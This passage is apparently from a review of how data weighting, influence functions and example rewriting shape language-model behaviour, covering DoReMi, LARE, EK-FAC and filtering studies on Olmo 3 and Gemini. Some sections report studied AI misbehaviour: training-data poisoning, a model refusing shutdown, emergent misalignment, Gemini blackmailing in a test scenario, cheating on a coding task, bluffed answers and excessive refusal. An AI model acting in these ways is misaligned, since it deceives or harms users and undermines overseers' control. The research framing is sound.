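where ℓᵢ is a running average of the domain's loss and πⱼ is domain j's share of the trained tokens. The denominator keeps the average weight at 1. The square root comes from a simple model of classification with some wrong labels, in which the random noise in the gradient grows with the square root of the loss. Dividing by that root gives each domain a similar amount of noise. Li and colleagues present this as a motivation for the rule, since nobody has shown that language models obey it.

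In their run with seven parts knowledge to one part mathematics, the weight of mathematics settled at 2.41 times that of knowledge, which implies that the loss on knowledge was about 5.8 times as high as the loss on mathematics. The model scored 32.24 on MMLU and 39.80 on GSM8K, close to the result of the best fixed weight. To find that fixed weight, they had to train a separate model for each candidate.

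They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens, with mathematics and code each making up a sixteenth of the mix:

| Test | Equal weights | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.13 | 34.96 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.72 | 46.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.80 | 24.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.68 | 24.39 |
| MBPP (programming) | 9.80 | 15.40 |

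The average gain was larger than the 5.90 points measured after 120 billion tokens. Each figure comes from one run, but the gains in mathematics and programming look too large to be chance. These gains don't show that weighting the loss is always better than adding data. In the shorter experiments, doubling the weight of mathematics also helped with a 3:1 mix, but the best mathematics result came from a mix with equal parts.

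Yuan and colleagues' tests seem to contradict this, because sampling in the chosen proportions led to a much lower loss than weighting the loss. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues used more extreme weights. Their loss-weighted batches drew equally from every domain, so web pages made up only a seventeenth of the examples, and each page had to count ten times to give web pages 59% of the influence. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², suggests that a batch with their final weights would be about as informative as an ordinary one 13% of its size, if all examples have equally noisy gradients. For LARE's mild weights, the figure is 86%.

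The same problem may explain why DoReMi's largest proxy performed so poorly. It was also trained on equal samples with unequal weights, and Xie and colleagues suspect that this mismatch was the cause. In *DoGE*, a proxy trained by rescaling gradients also performed worse than a model trained on resampled text, and worse even than one trained with equal weights.

### When weights stop mattering

Wu treats choosing mixture proportions as a problem specific to language models, since earlier networks usually trained on a single domain. Much of the theory of weighting comes from those earlier networks, and it is discouraging. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks chose the more heavily weighted class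 more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer predicted which class a network would choose more often.

A case with two training examples shows why. Put a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, and let the model give the positive class the probability σ(ax + b), with σ as in InstructGPT's reward model. The model switches from negative to positive at x = −b/a. If the positive example has weight k, the loss is

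k ln(1 + e^−(a+b)) + ln(1 + e^−(a−b))

Once the model classifies both examples correctly, it can always lower the loss further by increasing a, which makes it more confident. So a keeps growing. When a is large, the loss is close to k e^−(a+b) + e^−(a−b), and gradient descent brings the two terms into balance, which happens at b = ½ ln k. The boundary is then at

x = −ln k / (2a)

With k = 10, the value is −0.23 when a = 5, −0.12 when a = 10 and −0.06 when a = 20. Without weights it is 0. The weight shifts b by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as a grows.

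It does so very slowly, because a grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a = 5 to a = 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. This fits another of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, which fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle.

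*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of the effect. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in Group DRO, the method inside DoReMi. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. The weights affect the route to this solution, but any weighting that reaches zero error ends there. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and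 Group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. They also prove that very wide neural networks behave almost the same way.

A penalty on large parameters can preserve the effect of the weights. In the example with two points, it would stop the parameter a from growing. But Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. Deleting examples also had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, even where giving them less weight had none.

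The limit doesn't apply to pretraining on a huge corpus, because a model that reads most of its text only once is always predicting something new, and its loss stays far above zero. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises evidence that weights can still matter when training is finite, partly by balancing the data at hand against the data a developer cares about.

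Text also differs from the photographs in that a phrase can have more than one correct next word. Suppose one source continues a phrase with a certain word 80% of the time, another source does so 20% of the time, and nothing in the phrase reveals the source. With equal weights, the best prediction for that word is 50%. If the first source has three times the weight of the second, the best prediction is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%, and further training will not change this.

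Pretraining only partly avoids the conditions of the theorems, because a developer who greatly raises the weight of a small source has to repeat its documents, and the model may begin to memorise them. UniMax limits repetition, which guards against this. Fine-tuning for many passes on a few thousand examples comes even closer to those conditions, so the effect of the weights is likely to fade sooner than in pretraining.

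### A source is not a capability

A domain weight multiplies everything in the domain by the same number, so it cannot change the proportions within the domain. Suppose 1% of the Pile's web pages are clear worked explanations of the kind a developer wants. DoReMi's weights raise their share of training from 0.11% to 0.61%, but also raise the share of the other web pages from 11% to 60%, so there are still 99 other pages for every explanation.

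The same holds for harmful text. Wu cites a study in which poisoned documents making up 0.001% of the training data compromised a model's outputs without affecting its scores on standard tests. Lowering the weight of a whole source would make such documents rarer, but it would make the source's harmless documents rarer too. Weighting single examples is more precise, but changing what a model learns from a document requires rewriting it, for instance as an instruction with a response.

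A model can also learn the same capability from more than one source. DoReMi reduced the weight of Wikipedia, yet the model got better at TriviaQA, a set of questions whose answers come largely from Wikipedia. It must have learned some of those facts, or how to use them, from other text. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that defining domains by source gives only coarse control, and suggest finding smaller groups automatically. They also warn that with very small groups, a method that optimizes for the worst case could put all the weight on a few examples the model can't learn.

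### Labelling the skills

In *Skill-It* (2023), Chen, Roberts and colleagues tried to supply the missing labels by grouping training data by skill. They estimated which skills make others easier to learn and adjusted how often each group appeared as training went on. A developer who wants one skill might then train on its prerequisites as well. The method weights capabilities more directly than DoReMi does, but only to the extent that the groups match real skills, and a general corpus isn't sorted by skill.

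Newer work has a language model do the sorting. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to fine-tuning on MATH, a set of competition problems. In earlier work, a strong model had produced a list of mathematical skills and labelled each of the 7,500 training problems with the skills it requires. The student, the model to be improved, attempted 1,000 other problems. A reward model picked out its weak solutions, and GPT-4o-mini named the skills missing from each. The researchers then sampled training problems in proportion to how often the student had lacked the skills those problems require.

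As a comparison, they chose problems whose text resembled the ones the student had found difficult, with no mention of skills. Both selected sets had 9,500 examples, with several solutions to many of the problems. These are the scores on MATH:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| The original 7,500 problems | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Problems that resemble the difficult ones | 46.0 | 57.5 |
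| Problems chosen by missing skill | 51.5 | 58.4 |

For the Llama model, selecting training problems by missing skill scored 5.5 points higher than selecting them by resemblance to difficult problems. The missing skills were often basic ones, such as simple algebra, that selection by resemblance tended to miss, and they were not the most common skills in the training set. The advantage was much smaller for Qwen. It also nearly vanished on the test problems that were difficult for Llama, where selection by skill scored 26.6 and selection by resemblance 26.5. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new problems for the missing skills, the score on those test problems rose to 31.7, so new examples helped more there than a better choice among existing ones.

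These labels come closer to explicitly representing a capability than anything else in the reweighting methods, and they worked best where somebody could list the skills in advance. He and colleagues tested them on a few thousand problems in one subject. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents, most of which involve many skills at once, often including skills nobody has named. The labels also affect only which examples are chosen, so a problem chosen for its algebra still teaches the wording and layout of its solution.

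## Upweighting influential examples compared with rewriting them

He and colleagues could choose training problems by skill because someone had already listed the skills. Influence functions don't need such a list. A developer supplies a few examples of a behaviour, and the method estimates, for each training example, how the behaviour would change if that example counted slightly more. This score is a closer measure of an example's effect on the model than a topic or domain label. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can use such scores to change a model. Doubling or removing the weight of the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting their responses moved the behaviour in both directions.

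### What an influence score measures

Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss, and a developer raises the weight of one example, z, by a small amount ε. The minimum moves, and the parameters move with it. The influence of z on a behaviour f is the rate at which f changes as ε grows:

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z,θ)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∇ℓ(z,θ) | The gradient of the example's loss. Extra weight pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. |
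| H | The Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around θ |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H. With a single parameter, it means dividing by the curvature: where the loss curves steeply, the other examples soon resist the push, and the parameter moves little. |
| ∇f(θ)ᵀ | The rate at which the behaviour changes with each parameter, multiplied entry by entry with the rest and added up |

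The measure of the behaviour has to be a number that varies smoothly with the parameters. Luo and colleagues used the model's average log-probability for the tokens in responses that show the behaviour.

Take a model with two parameters and let H be the identity matrix, so that the curvature is 1 in both directions. If ∇f = (1, 0) and ∇ℓ = (−0.5, 2), the influence is

−(1 × −0.5 + 0 × 2) = +0.5

More weight on this example should therefore strengthen the behaviour. But the parameters move in proportion to (0.5, −2), so the second parameter moves four times as far as the first. The score leaves out this larger movement because f does not depend on the second parameter. If the model's arithmetic had the gradient (0, 1), the same example would have an influence of −2 on arithmetic. A developer who looked only at the first score would weaken arithmetic four times as much as they strengthened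 the behaviour. To notice this in advance, they would have to compute separate scores for arithmetic and everything else they hoped to preserve.

### Approximating the curvature

H has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, which is too many to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates H by ignoring interactions between layers and building each layer's curvature from two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 280 trillion entries to 34 million. EK-FAC takes the main directions of curvature from these matrices, then uses data to estimate the amount of curvature in each direction more accurately.

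In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for pretraining text that influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top results merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top result was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew has to leave.

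Real models do not satisfy the formula's assumptions, since developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and H may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant to the curvature. Grosse and colleagues explain that the score then estimates the more local effect of fitting the example slightly better while keeping the model close to its current parameters and outputs. They expect such estimates to miss large reorganisations of a model during training.

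### Whether the scores find the right examples

In an early use of influence in instruction tuning, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) chose 5% of about 270,000 examples for a particular task. The method briefly trains a model on a random sample, then compares each candidate's gradient with the gradients of a few examples from the task. It leaves out H but adjusts for Adam, the usual optimiser in fine-tuning. It compares only the directions of the gradients, because the averaged gradients of short responses are larger and would otherwise dominate the selection. Across three models and three tests, training on the chosen examples gave scores 0.6 to 3.7 points higher than training on a random 5%. In five of the nine comparisons, it also beat training on the full dataset.

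*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives much less reason for confidence in influence methods. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. It then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly the cause. But when the researchers traced harmful responses back to the training data, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time. Simply comparing the model's internal activations did so 97.7% of the time. None of the three influence methods used EK-FAC, and they worked much better when half the examples were harmful.

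A more recent experiment helps explain the errors. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern. They kept only the test questions that the full model alone answered correctly, then checked whether the ten most influential sentences for each contained the pattern. With K-FAC, which omits EK-FAC's final correction, 86% did for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the rest were loosely relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee may help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself" rather than "herself".

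Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences with the highest influence scores mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and 19% mentioned both. Influence scores can therefore help find useful evidence without identifying the example that states what the model learned.

### Doubling, deleting and rewriting

The main behaviour Luo and colleagues studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC and 300 such questions to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They then took the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples for each model, each 2.5% of the data. Upweighting the highest-scoring examples should make a model abstain more, and upweighting the lowest-scoring ones should make it abstain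 less.

They then retrained each base model, either giving a group of examples a weight of 2 or 0, or keeping the group's instructions and replacing its responses. The replacements were 80 ways of declining to answer or 20 ways of agreeing to comply. They made the same changes to random groups of the same size. The order of the examples stayed fixed, so reshuffling could not explain the differences.

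Doubling an example's weight corresponds to ε = 1/N, where N is the number of examples, and deleting it corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the formula predicts that the two will have opposite effects of about the same size. Neither change had a reliable effect. The shifts were unstable during training, did not consistently exceed those from random examples, and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Other weights, and groups half or twice as large, gave no clearer pattern.

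Rewriting did. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, after Luo and colleagues had replaced one group's responses with abstentions:

| Model | No change | Random group rewritten | Highest-scoring group rewritten | Lowest-scoring group rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
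| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The better of the two selected groups beat the random group by 10 to 16 points in every model. Responses that agreed to comply lowered abstention instead, and rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, whether it raised or lowered abstention. The gains were largest for the two kinds of question that Luo and colleagues had used for scoring. For questions that lacked necessary context, the selected groups often did worse than random ones.

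These figures overstate how much better the models became at recognising unanswerable questions. Accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions combined changed by less than 1.5 points in every case, because the models also declined more questions they should have answered. The smallest model's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to 36.2%. It fell about as much when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples, so the drop came from the rewriting, not the choice of examples.

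Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples had the largest effect in the other three models in the table, but in Gemma3-4B it brought less than two points more than rewriting random ones. Gemma's ranking of the data also differed. Between 12% and 15% of its lowest-scoring examples were among the highest-scoring for each of the other models, an unusually large overlap between opposite ends of the rankings. Luo and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference in effect, but they did not test it.

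### The same test on refusals

The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with the refusal of harmful requests as the target. These are its safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the unmodified training run scored 84.1%:

| Change | Highest-scoring group | Lowest-scoring group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Weight of 0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
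| Rewritten to refuse | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten to comply | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Doubling the weights moved both groups' scores slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the highest-scoring group to comply halved the score. This test left little room for improvement. But on harder requests designed to get around refusals, rewriting the same group to refuse raised the score from 79.2% to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 79.5%.

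On those harder requests, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring group, lowering the score to 34.6% compared with 33.4%. Luo and colleagues also report a drawback of the rewriting that encouraged refusal: the score on XSTest, which checks for excessive refusal, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%. This drop is hard to interpret because rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the score to 25.2%.

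### Why a new response does more than a new weight

Influence estimates predict the effect of a very small change, whereas a full retraining run is a large one. The selected examples interact with each other and with the rest of the data, and each early training step changes the gradients at all later steps. Li, Zhao and colleagues raise the more basic objection that changes in a language model's parameters are a poor guide to changes in its behavior.

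A second limit would remain even if the score were perfect, because a weight can only strengthen or weaken the lesson already in an example. Similarly, DoReMi's weights could not change the mix within a domain. In the two-parameter case, a weight of w contributes w × (0.5, −2) to the step, so the second parameter moves four times as far as the first whatever w is. A different response to the same instruction has a different gradient, perhaps (−1, 0.1), which would move the parameters by (1, −0.1) and strengthen the behaviour with almost no side effect.

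One of the low-scoring examples asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The original response is a bluff that vaguely compares their atmosphere. Doubling the example's weight trains the model to bluff more, and deleting it removes one bluff from a dataset that probably contains many. Rewriting the response to say that the model doesn't know the pieces, an answer the question allows, turns it into an example of admitting ignorance.

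Rewriting can also produce larger gradients than upweighting. Doubling the weight of a token that the model already predicts well adds very little, whereas a replacement token with a probability of 0.02 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.98 on its logit.

This may also be why the lowest-scoring examples were usually the best ones to rewrite. Luo and colleagues also chose examples by how strongly the model's internal activations marked a question as unanswerable. Rewriting those examples to comply had a large effect, but rewriting them to abstain did little, probably because many of the responses already abstained. Rewriting seems to work best on examples whose question is relevant to the behaviour but whose answer is wrong.

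Rewriting examples requires somebody to know what the right answer looks like. A developer can write 80 general refusals to use as templates, but templates could not correct 1,600 faulty proofs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviours with a clear response for and against.

### Where selection by influence has worked

*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of pool as LESS and also kept 5% of it, but gave more weight to target examples for which the model already preferred the desired response. On TyDi QA, a set of questions in several languages, its selection beat a random one by 4 to 9 points in all four models, averaged over three runs. On MMLU, it did slightly better than random in two models and slightly worse in the other two.

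These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues because they come from a far larger change to the data. Keeping only 5% of the examples raises their share of the training weight from 5% to 100%, while doubling the weight of 2.5% of the examples raises their share from 2.5% to only 4.9%.

Deletion gives a closer comparison. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct examples and harmful ones, such as faulty mathematics or insecure code, then removed the examples their method ranked as most harmful and retrained. This lowered the rate of dishonest answers in all 20 settings, by about 4 percentage points on average. Removing examples ranked by LESS lowered the rate in only 7 settings and raised it in 9. These results each come from a single run, but they suggest deletion can work when a dataset contains a distinct harmful group and the target is well defined. The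 next case concerns broader behaviours of assistants, which rarely have such a clear source.

Influence can also help a developer decide what kind of data to collect. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports that difficult math and coding problems had the most influence on mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks contributed most to reasoning about code. However, individual examples are scored separately. Xia and colleagues point out that two copies of the same example get equally high scores, although the second adds little. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) addresses this by combining influence with a preference for varied examples.

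### Weights on single tokens

A weight on a whole example still covers its facts, its reasoning and its opening phrase alike. Some researchers therefore weight each token of the response separately and minimise

−Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the instruction, yₜ the response's token at position t and mₜ its weight. In a method called DFT, mₜ is the probability that the model in training currently gives the token. This reduces the influence of tokens the model finds unlikely, on the theory that fitting them would distort what it already knows.

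Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, kept the rule but took the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. They call this version PriFT-prob. A second version, PriFT-mass, keeps a token if tokens no more likely than it, including the token itself, hold at least half of the frozen model's probability, and drops it otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 worked solutions and gave it 16 attempts at each problem in five mathematics tests:

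| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| Equal weights | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.65 | 68.62 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 | 69.60 |

DFT made the model more accurate but narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as reinforcement learning did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Changing only the source of the weights prevented this narrowing.

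The reason is a feedback loop. The push on a token's score is m(1 − p), where m is the token's weight and p is its probability. A token that starts with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.09 under either method. If training on other tokens then lowers its probability to 0.01, DFT lowers the weight too, and the push shrinks to about 0.01. With the weight frozen at 0.1, the push rises to 0.099, so the model can still learn the token. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern in a model trained with DFT on medical questions, where initially likely tokens approached a probability of 1 and the least likely ones approached 0.

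Performance dropped substantially when the frozen weights came from a copy of the model that had already trained on 2,000 examples, so freezing the weights is not enough by itself. The original model's probabilities seem to be useful because they record what the model had learned before the correction began, as the starting model does in InstructGPT's penalty.

But tokens that the model already rates as likely are not always useful for training. In a smaller experiment on medical questions, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on only half of the tokens, chosen by the frozen model's probabilities. It scored 30.6% with the more likely half and 35.7% with the less likely half, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. They acknowledge that in specialised subjects the unlikely tokens may contain the knowledge a model lacks, which is one reason they developed PriFT-mass.

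## Olmo 3 and Gemini: removing the examples thought to cause a behaviour

An assistant's general habits, such as its politics or how it comforts a distressed user, are hard to trace to particular examples. In 2026, researchers tried to find and delete the fine-tuning examples that caused such habits in Olmo 3, and investigated why similar filtering had failed on Gemini. Deleting the examples reduced refusals, but most of the other habits remained.

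### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, provided the reason to look at fine-tuning data. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's own data, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. They tested the models on harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, dilemmas with a misaligned option, and a programming task that allowed cheating. They also graded responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The models with only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the production models on all of these.

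The team had not expected this result, and limits the claim to current Gemini models. In the comments, readers suggested that Google's reinforcement learning may do little for safety, in which case other companies' models could look quite different, and that the tests may miss the behaviours that reinforcement learning changes. One reader asked how the pretrained models score without any fine-tuning, since the comparison does not separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining. Another asked whether the experiment used the same data and settings as the production run, which affects how closely the two versions can be compared.

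If the fine-tuning responses came from an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning could also pass on what that model had learned. Even so, the result made fine-tuning data an obvious place to intervene. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list this work among Google DeepMind's efforts to align current Gemini models, in the hope that the methods will carry over to more capable ones.

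### Four ways to find the responsible examples

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, scored Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples for their contribution to a behaviour, deleted the highest-scoring ones and trained again. To reduce the compute needed for repeated training, they used LoRA on the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model and a sample of about 25,000 examples, 1% of the published dataset.

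They chose seven behaviours that differed between the midtrained and fine-tuned models: using bold type and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to 100 questions for each behaviour. The researchers scored the training examples in four ways:

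| Method | How it scores an example |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | Gemini 3 Flash reads the example and rates how much it might encourage the behaviour |
| Probe | A linear classifier checks whether the model's activations on the example resemble those on responses that show the behaviour |
| Activation shift | The researchers compare how fine-tuning changed the activations on the example with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour |
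| EK-FAC | Gradients give an estimate of the example's influence, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments |

They first tested the methods where they knew the answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment, which the next case describes. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest:

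| Examples removed | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Chosen by activation shift | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Chosen by probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Chosen by LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| All the risky advice | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge missed 163 of the bad examples, but these were too few to produce any misaligned answers in 800. EK-FAC found slightly more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as many misaligned answers, so the number found is not the only thing that matters. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, also found that filtering by attribution scores could substantially raise or lower emergent misalignment. A simple score of each example's harmfulness could also identify the important ones.

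### Habits that survived deletion

On Olmo 3's real fine-tuning data, the same methods mostly failed. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples for each behaviour, and in a second round the top 25%. Except for refusal, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. In one case, removing the examples selected by a probe seemed to stop the model from referring to ethical frameworks. But the retrained model also behaved like the midtrained one on every other test, so that training run had apparently failed to produce much of an assistant.

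The clearest failure involved the phrase "your feelings are valid". About 0.2% of the examples, or 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples could easily have included all of these, yet the model used the phrase as often as before. The judge may have been poorly suited to this task because it was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. But the other three methods had no such instructions and also failed.

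When the researchers fine-tuned the midtrained model on only the coding problems in the data, it still began to lean liberal and to present both sides of an issue. It also used more bold type and validated feelings more often, though these increases were smaller than with the full data.

The researchers stripped the bold markers from the training data and left the rest of the text alone, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. Bold type should have been the easiest behaviour to remove, because a program can find every instance of it.

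A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help got a different result. Removing bold from the right part of the data reduced bold in the model's answers, but removing it only from the coding examples, as the commenter understood the original test to have done, did not. The replication also found bold in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions were different. If the higher figure is more accurate, there was much less bold for fine-tuning to add. The commenter warned that the replication might have subtle errors, so the bold result remains unsettled.

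### When no example is necessary

A behaviour can depend on the data without depending on any particular part of it. Suppose that half of the 25,000 examples push the model toward sounding like a typical assistant, and that any 3,000 of them are enough to produce this behaviour. A perfect attribution method that removes 25% of the data would take out 6,250 of these examples and leave another 6,250, more than twice as many as are needed. Removing any single example would change nothing, so its true influence would be close to zero. Google DeepMind says more generally that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, and fails when any large enough subset can produce the behaviour.

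Refusal did not have this redundancy. Removing the examples chosen by the judge or the probe lowered the refusal rate, and training on coding problems alone did not raise it. To test whether the selected examples were the cause, Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of them to the coding data. Refusals returned and were more common than in the model trained on all the data except the top 10%.

### Taught in fine-tuning or already there

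The habits that remained could have come from weak signals spread across all the fine-tuning data. Or the midtrained model may already have had them as part of a persona, a consistent character it can produce, and fine-tuning may only have made it adopt that persona more reliably. The second explanation is plausible because some of Olmo 3's midtraining data came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data.

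Rosser and Lee found some support for it. The midtrained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for their fine-tuned model. When they made the midtrained model begin its reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, all seven behaviours moved toward the fine-tuned model's levels, and some reached them. Differences remained for bold type, validation of feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that were also weaker after training on coding alone.

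In another test, the researchers took responses from Ai2's official fine-tuned Olmo 3, cut them off just before one of the behaviours appeared, and had both that model and the midtrained one continue. Most of the behaviours appeared in both models' continuations, but refusal and validation of feelings did not, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught them. Yet deleting examples worked only on refusal. A persona from midtraining therefore cannot explain every case where deletion failed, and the signals that teach a model to validate feelings may be spread more widely than the phrase itself.

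The researchers also repeated two of the removal experiments on a version of Olmo 3 from before midtraining. This version needed four times as much fine-tuning to behave like a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially for validation of feelings at 10%, and training on a narrow part of the data reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. Both differences fit the idea that midtraining forms much of the persona before fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may be illusory, because models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too.

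The model in these experiments is a much weaker assistant than the official Olmo 3, which gives usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often. Fine-tuning on the full dataset might teach some habits that fine-tuning on a 1% sample only brings out.

### The same prompts with different teachers

Deleting examples changes both the prompts and the responses in a dataset. To separate their effects, Google DeepMind kept the prompts fixed and changed the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. The post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* calls this method post-training diffing. A developer compares two training pipelines, only one of which produces a certain trait, and swaps parts between them until the trait appears or disappears.

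The researchers studied three traits of Gemini. The first is date confusion, in which the model expresses doubt that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year. The second is blackmailing someone when given the opportunity in a contrived test scenario. The third is expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them four times, each time with responses from a different source. The sources were Olmo's original dataset, whose teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and three other models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The student model showed date confusion and blackmailed when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original responses. Training on responses from Kimi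 or GLM also made the student behave more like its teacher.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, but hardly depended on the teacher. It may come from prompts that only Gemini's data contains, or from the responses to them.

Date confusion may also be less specific to Gemini than the experiment suggests. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick comparison and found that Google's open Gemma models showed only slightly more doubt about the date than a Qwen model did.

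### Swapping responses and dropping prompts

To find the prompts that mattered, the researchers then used an automatic grader, which marked 734 of the 10,000 prompts because Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and 540 because one of the responses involved roleplay. The next table shows the pattern for date confusion, separating the 734 date prompts from the rest. The last two columns use invented numbers as an illustration. Gemini's responses add 5 points on the date prompts and 3 on the others, Olmo's subtract the same amounts, and the function σ from InstructGPT's reward model turns the total into a probability.

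| Responses to date prompts | Responses to other prompts | Date confusion in the experiment | Invented score | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present | 5 + 3 = 8 | over 99% |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Present | 3 | 95% |
| Olmo | Gemini | Largely absent | −5 + 3 = −2 | 12% |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present | 5 − 3 = 2 | 88% |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo | Largely absent | −3 | 5% |

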